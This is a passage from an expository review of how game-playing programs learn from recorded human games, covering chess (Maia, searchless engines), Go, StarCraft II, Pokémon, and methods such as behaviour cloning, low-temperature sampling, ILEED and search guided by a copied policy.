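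If the helper can step in repeatedly, the human values become less accurate, because the person no longer plays all the remaining moves. At a rating of 800, the human-value moves still did better when the helper replaced up to half the moves. At 2400, they did better only when it replaced up to about 5%, and beyond that Stockfish's moves helped more.

These simulations partly favour the human-value moves, because the same network that chose them also played out the games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore tested the moves with 20 people, who played 600 games. Each participant took over a position after one of the three kinds of move and played on at blitz speed against the network, which imitated a human opponent. Participants rated below 2000 got significantly better results after the human-value moves than after either alternative. In the weakest group, the advantage over Stockfish's moves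 was more than 35 percentage points. Players rated above 2000 did about equally well after human-value moves and Stockfish's moves.

The large effects come from unusual positions. To make a difference visible in 600 games, the researchers used only positions where the network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. The strongest players showed no advantage, which suggests that these predictions were wrong for them. The selection could explain this. If the typical advantage at a high rating is 0.3 points, many of the positions with a predicted advantage of 20 may be ones where the network made a large error.

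This study used the result of the game as the reward and did not infer one. The records showed how both players continue, which a value also depends on. For a coach or a human player choosing an opening, a value that reflects this can be more useful than a perfect evaluation. The same move can also be good against one opponent and bad against another, so a value learned from games between equally rated players may not hold when one player is much stronger.

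### Payoffs that no rulebook lists

The objection that the reward is already known doesn't apply to security or markets, where no rule specifies how much more a poacher values one part of a park than another, or what it costs a firm to enter a market. IRL has the most to add in these cases, but they are also the hardest to check.

The security experiments described earlier used simulated attackers with known rewards, so they don't show that real attackers behave in the assumed way.

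Economists have worked with real decisions for longer. Igami compares Bonanza with John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used Zurcher's record of engine replacements to estimate the preferences behind them. Because Zurcher had no opponent, it was practical for Rust to solve the whole problem again for each guess at those preferences. Aguirregabiria and Mira also used real records in a setting with several competing decision-makers, studying firms that entered and left Chilean retail markets.

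These studies show that the methods can produce estimates from real data. Unlike a simulation, they can't show how close the estimates are to the true payoffs, because nobody knows the true payoffs. Hoki and Kaneko could enter Bonanza in a tournament and see whether its weights won games. An economist can check whether the estimated costs predict later decisions, but as the coordination game showed, payoffs that predict play well under the old conditions can still be wrong about outcomes that never occurred.

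## How strong a player can be made from recorded games?

A program that "learned from human games" may owe its strength to several different things:

- human moves, which the program learns to predict, as in behaviour cloning
- game results, which show what the recorded moves tended to lead to
- engine labels, which are scores or move choices from an existing program that the new one learns to reproduce
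- search or self-play, which means looking ahead during a game or training on new games against itself

Only the moves and results come from the recorded players. Engine labels pass on the skill of an existing program, and search and self-play require the rules of the game or a simulator. A single rating for the finished program doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Go

Before deep neural networks, the best programs predicted 36.9% of the moves in one large collection of Go games and 40.9% in another, according to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a twelve-layer network on professional games that predicted 55% of moves, matching the accuracy of a 6 dan human player. Playing without search, the network beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in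 97% of games and played as well as a program that simulated two million positions per move. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reported 57.3% accuracy for a network trained on about 145,000 games from the KGS Go server.

AlphaGo's developers began in the same way. Plaat reports that they took 29 million positions from internet games, kept one million for testing, and trained a network for three weeks until it predicted 57% of the moves. They then improved it with a day of self-play, about 1.3 million games. Without any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that uses search. Plaat reports that a network trained only on human moves won 11%, although this may have been an earlier network rather than AlphaGo's. If the two figures are comparable, self-play added about 660 Elo points.

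The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 also searched, and it judged positions partly by winning chances learned from self-play. We can therefore infer little from these victories about how well a plain copy of human play would have done. Oddly, the search worked better when the weaker, human-trained network suggested the moves. The developers guessed that this network suggested a wider range of moves. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and used no human games.

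Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that Go programs trained only by imitation had not got past mid-expert level on online servers, even though they learned from top players' games. Their own network predicted 57.8% of professional moves, only slightly more than networks from 2015 had predicted on a different collection of games.

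### Chess: predicting people

Some chess researchers want accurate prediction for its own sake. The Maia programs, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), were designed to play like people of a chosen strength, including their mistakes. Each of the nine programs was trained on Lichess games from one rating band between 1100 and 1999. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single network that covers all skill levels. Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also models how long people think and when they resign.

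The most accurate of these programs is Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). It is built from a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts the connections between squares to the position. The table shows how often each program's top choice matched the move a person played in 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game and all positions after a player's clock first dropped below 30 seconds.

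| Program | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the one closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

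Maia and Maia-2 receive only the current position, while the other programs also receive some of the game's history. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3's accuracy rose substantially when it received the seven previous positions, and that adding more made no significant difference. The best move hardly ever depends on those positions, so people's choices must depend on more than the state of the game, contrary to what most of the IRL methods described earlier assume.

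*UniMaia* (2026) goes a step further and lets the user steer a human-like chess program with prompts in ordinary language.

Good predictions don't guarantee strong play. Jacob and colleagues point out that the strongest of the original Maia programs is hundreds of Elo points weaker than the players it imitates. Monroe and colleagues judged Maia-3 by its predictions, so it is unclear how far the newer network has closed that gap.

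### Chess: copying an engine

Programs that learn from engines instead of people are much stronger. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters to reproduce an engine's evaluations. The program evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that scores best, without looking further ahead.

A program's rating depends on its opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that the same program rates 2895 against people in Lichess blitz but 2299 in a tournament of engines. The Lichess rating is 900 to 1,000 points above the ratings of the players the strongest Maia imitates. However, Maia's developers chose to imitate club players, so the gap doesn't measure how strong a program imitating grandmasters would be.

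Monroe and colleagues also trained their architecture on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself using search. The network learned to predict what share of the search each move in a position had received. On the engine scale, it reached 2374 by playing its top choice and 2466 by evaluating the position after every legal move, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter program. Playing the top choice takes less than a fiftieth of that program's computation. When the developers put the network into Leela's full search, it added more than 100 points, and Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

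Maia-3 and this network share an architecture, but Maia-3 predicts club players' blunders while this network plays at about master strength, mainly because their training data contains moves by different players. The evidence for master strength is limited. According to Miłosz and colleagues, such programs have been tested against people only in online blitz games and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

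Miłosz and colleagues then asked whether self-play could improve the 2374 network. They argue that training a network to copy a search prepares it poorly for playing without one, because the way a search divides its effort among moves is a noisy guide to which move wins without search, and because the training positions come from games between players that used search. So they trained the network further on games against itself, with neither side using search.

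This kind of training can narrow a program's play too much. Without a safeguard, the network ended up playing a single opening line. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network liked:

the sum over moves a of p₀(a) × ln(p₀(a) / p(a))

where p₀ is the original network's probability and p the new one's. If a move falls from 20% to 0.1%, its term in the sum is 0.2 × ln 200, or about 1.06. The more usual penalty swaps p and p₀, and the same move would then contribute almost nothing.

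The gains were small. The best version gained 17 Elo points (±8) over the original, with 361 wins, 318 draws and 321 losses. Because it was picked from many versions, its true gain is probably smaller. Training with the usual penalty worked equally well in games but lost more of the solutions to the hardest puzzles. Another copy, trained directly on tactical puzzles, solved 96.8% of a test set, up from 93.9%, but lost about 260 Elo points, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for testing in games.

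Self-play mostly helped with puzzles that the original network had come close to solving. It solved no puzzles where the original network had given the solution less than about a 5% chance. The training lasted only 2,000 steps, and a longer run might solve more.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act in real time and see only part of the map. A program has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved through further play. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how strong a program could become from records alone, using 1.4 million games by players in the top 22%.

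The table gives Elo ratings on a scale where the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat is rated 1000. The game has three races with different units, and some versions of AlphaStar used a separate network for each race.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar, cloning only, one network for all races | 1171 |
| AlphaStar, cloning only, one network per race, extra training on top players' games | 1545 |
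| Mathieu and colleagues, cloning | 1380 |
| The same, with extra training on top players' wins | 1485 |
| Mathieu and colleagues, learning from moves and results | 1563 |
| Mathieu and colleagues, moves and results, with search during play | 1578 |
| AlphaStar Final, with further training through play | 2968 |

The amount of data mattered as much as its quality. A clone trained on all the selected games beat the built-in opponent 84% of the time. The win rate fell to 65% when the clone trained only on top players' games, and to 51% when it trained only on their wins. Training first on all the selected games and then on top players' wins raised the win rate to 89%.

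To learn from results, the program estimates the chance of winning from each recorded situation. It then becomes more likely to choose a recorded action if the player's chances improved after it. This lets it copy a losing player's good actions and ignore a winning player's mistakes.

A learner with only the records can't test actions that nobody took. The methods that worked estimated the value of the human players' own policy and improved on that policy once. Repeatedly updating the estimates to match the new policy made results better at first and then worse. Using search to train the policy also failed, because the program settled on a few actions whose value it overestimated. Ordinary deep Q-learning won no games against the built-in opponent.

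The best offline program is rated 1,390 points below AlphaStar Final, which corresponds to winning about one game in 3,000 against it. AlphaStar Final also had a separate network for each race and several orders of magnitude more computing power, so its training on new games doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Pokémon

In competitive Pokémon, two players bring teams of creatures and usually choose their actions at the same time, without knowing the opponent's full team. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, collected 475,000 human battles from the site Pokémon Showdown. The site's logs show only what a spectator saw, so they reconstructed each player's view, using statistics on popular teams to fill in details that the battle never revealed.

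Their network treats the opponent as part of the environment but doesn't assume that one policy describes every opponent. It reads the whole battle so far, so it can adapt to the team and habits of the person it is facing. Training minimises

the sum over recorded actions of −w × ln π(action | battle so far)

With w = 1 for every action, this is behaviour cloning. In another version, w is 1 if the network estimates that the action was better than the policy's average choice, and 0 otherwise.

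Pokémon Showdown estimates each player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The largest policy trained only on human battles had an estimated chance of 41% to 58% across four versions of the game. Adding millions of battles among the researchers' own programs raised this to between 64% and 80%, which put the program in the top 10% of active players. The very best people have estimates of 74% to 90%. Human battles made up only about a fifth of the final training data, so the program's ranking is not a result of human replays alone.

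Self-play battles with realistic teams made the program much better against its own earlier version, but not consistently better against people, whom it played as if they were that earlier version. Self-play with deliberately unusual teams worked better. The final program still sometimes makes senseless moves in long battles, especially against rare teams.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026), a newer program for a different format of the game, relies on searching for an equilibrium during play. It won about 59% of its 150 matches against people, and the site's estimate of its chance of beating a random opponent is 72% to 74%. The formats are too different to tell which program is stronger.

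This table sorts the main systems in all four games by what was used to build them. "Results" means the outcomes of recorded human games. Maia and Maia-3 learned to predict results as well as moves, but without added search they choose moves using only their move predictions.

| System | Human moves | Results | Engine labels | Search or self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's first network | Yes | No | No | No |
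| AlphaGo in its matches | Yes | No | No | Both |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | No | No | No | Both |
| Maia and Maia-3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Searchless chess, 270 million parameters | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monroe and colleagues' searchless engine | No | No | Yes | No |
| Miłosz and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Self-play |
| AlphaStar's cloned version | Yes | No | No | No |
| Best offline StarCraft program | Yes | Yes | No | Search |
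| AlphaStar Final | Yes | No | No | Self-play |
| Pokémon, human battles only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pokémon, final version | Yes | Yes | No | Self-play |

### Averaging out individual mistakes

A perfect copy of a group of players can't do better than the best of them. It picks each move with the group's average probability, so its expected reward is the average of theirs.

A model that copies a group of players can do better by choosing popular moves more often than the group did. One way is to raise each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the best of five moves and 15% choose each of the others. The copy finds the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1 and 64% of the time at τ = 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe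 choosing moves at a low temperature as a majority vote among the recorded players.

One experiment trained networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than a set cap. The networks saw only the written moves and results, never a board or the rules, and lost the game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

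Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the network with the lowest cap, cutting the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised its winning chances by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because stronger players are more alike. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the 1500 group did choose from a narrower range of moves. They describe a 1000-rated player as resembling a 1500-rated player with random errors, but say a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. A simpler possibility is that a network of that size can't play much better than 1500 without being given the board position, since none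 of the networks got much beyond that rating.

The original Maia chess programs show a similar pattern. Jacob and colleagues report that at low temperatures the weakest programs seem to outplay the people they imitate, while the strongest doesn't. In StarCraft, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised a clone's win rate against the game's built-in opponent from 84% to 88%.

A vote can't remove a mistake that is more common than the right move. If 40% of players fall into a trap and only 35% see the right reply, a model that copies them at a very low temperature falls into the trap every time.

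### Giving better players more weight

A vote counts every player equally. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called ILEED that estimates how skilled each player is while it learns the policy. It needs to know who made each move but not how good anyone is. In a position with m available actions, it assumes that player i chooses action a with probability

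ρᵢ × π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ) / m

Here π\* is a shared best policy, and ρᵢ is the player's skill, from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. The method looks for the policy and skills that make the recorded actions most probable.

Suppose a strong player picks the best of five moves 84% of the time and a weak player 36%, and both otherwise choose evenly among the other four. A clone trained on their pooled games picks the best move 60% of the time. Skills of 0.8 and 0.2 explain the record exactly if the best policy always picks that move, but skills of 1 and 0.25 explain it equally well if the best policy picks it 84% of the time. The same kind of ambiguity exists between β and the size of the rewards. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the record determines the policy if the skills each position requires are already known and the players' skills in different positions are linked in suitable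 ways.

They tried the method on Lichess endgames with only kings and pawns, dividing the players into five groups by rating without revealing which group was stronger. The estimated skills came out in the right order, from 0.921 to 0.933. To measure playing quality, they used Stockfish to calculate how much each move worsened the position, in pawns:

| Policy | Average loss per move |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 12.30 |
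| Behaviour cloning | 4.00 |
| ILEED | 3.27 |

These losses are huge because a position with an unavoidable checkmate counts as −100. Very roughly, ILEED blunders into a forced mate on 3% of its moves, compared with 4% for cloning and 12% for random play. At 3% a move, a player has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 30 moves. ILEED improves on cloning but is still far from playing endgames well. Like the networks in *Transcendence*, it had to learn without being given the rules.

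A simulated task shows more clearly how ILEED can surpass the demonstrators it learns from. Three demonstrators each mastered one part of a three-part task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best of them scored 0.44 out of 1, while ILEED scored 0.70 by learning each part from the demonstrator who was good at it. When all three demonstrators were good at every part, ILEED scored slightly lower than they did.

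An easier method is available when the records include ratings. Mathieu and colleagues gave their StarCraft network each player's rating as an input during training, then set that input to the maximum rating when the network played.

Learning from results could in principle go further than either method, because it can reveal a mistake that almost everyone makes, as long as someone occasionally plays the right move. The evidence so far is modest. The Pokémon policy trained only on human battles was about as good as an average active player and well below the best.

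### Looking ahead with a copied policy

Jacob and colleagues added search to programs that had learned from human games. Their search plays out possible continuations, and in each position it next explores the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × π_H(a | s) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q is the move's average result so far, according to a value estimate that the same program learned. π_H is the probability that the cloned policy gives the move, N is the number of continuations explored from the position, and n(a) is how many of them began with this move. After exploring, the program chooses each move with probability proportional to how often it explored that move. A large c keeps it close to the cloned policy, and a small c makes it rely more on its value estimates.

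The table shows how often the programs predicted human moves after exploring 50 continuations. Each Maia program predicted the moves of players at the rating level it had trained on, and the Go network predicted the moves of professionals.

| Program | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
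| Maia, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A little search made every program more human-like, but too much made it less so. The improvement in chess was greatest for the strongest players, who presumably look further ahead. With some settings that improved the predictions, the program also won more than 90% of games against the same program without search, a difference of about 380 Elo points. Part of that difference may be because the opponent chose its moves at temperature 1 and so kept all its copied blunders. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people.

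Search also helped in StarCraft, where it raised the rating of one of Mathieu and colleagues' programs from 1425 to 1578. For predicting human moves, a better network can help more than search. Maia-3 without search predicts them more accurately than Allie with search.

### What human records still add

AlphaZero became strong at chess without human games, but human records are still essential for playing like a person. A program can't use the rules alone to predict what a 1200-rated player will overlook. Training partners and teaching programs need such predictions. Narayanan and colleagues also needed them in their experiments, to choose moves that people could follow up successfully.

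Records also contain conventions, which matter when players' interests overlap. In the coordination game, suppose two people have always picked 2. A program trained by self-play may settle on 1, which has a higher payoff if both players choose it. Paired with one of these people, it would get nothing, while a clone would match every time. Similarly, Jacob and colleagues note that a self-driving car at a four-way stop should follow the drivers' custom rather than invent its own.

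One search method for games with simultaneous moves has each player maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate people. It was tested on Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, in a version without messages between players. The program predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played much better. Human conventions matter less for winning in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the game's value on average against any opponent.

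Finally, records provide a starting point where exploration is hard. A program choosing at random among 10²⁶ actions would hardly ever carry out a plan long enough to win a game of StarCraft, and so would have few wins to learn from. A cloned policy already beats the built-in opponent most of the time, and AlphaStar could improve on that by playing. The starting point can also limit a program. In the searchless chess experiments, self-play promoted moves that were already likely under the copied policy, but it didn't recover solutions that had almost no probability under that policy.
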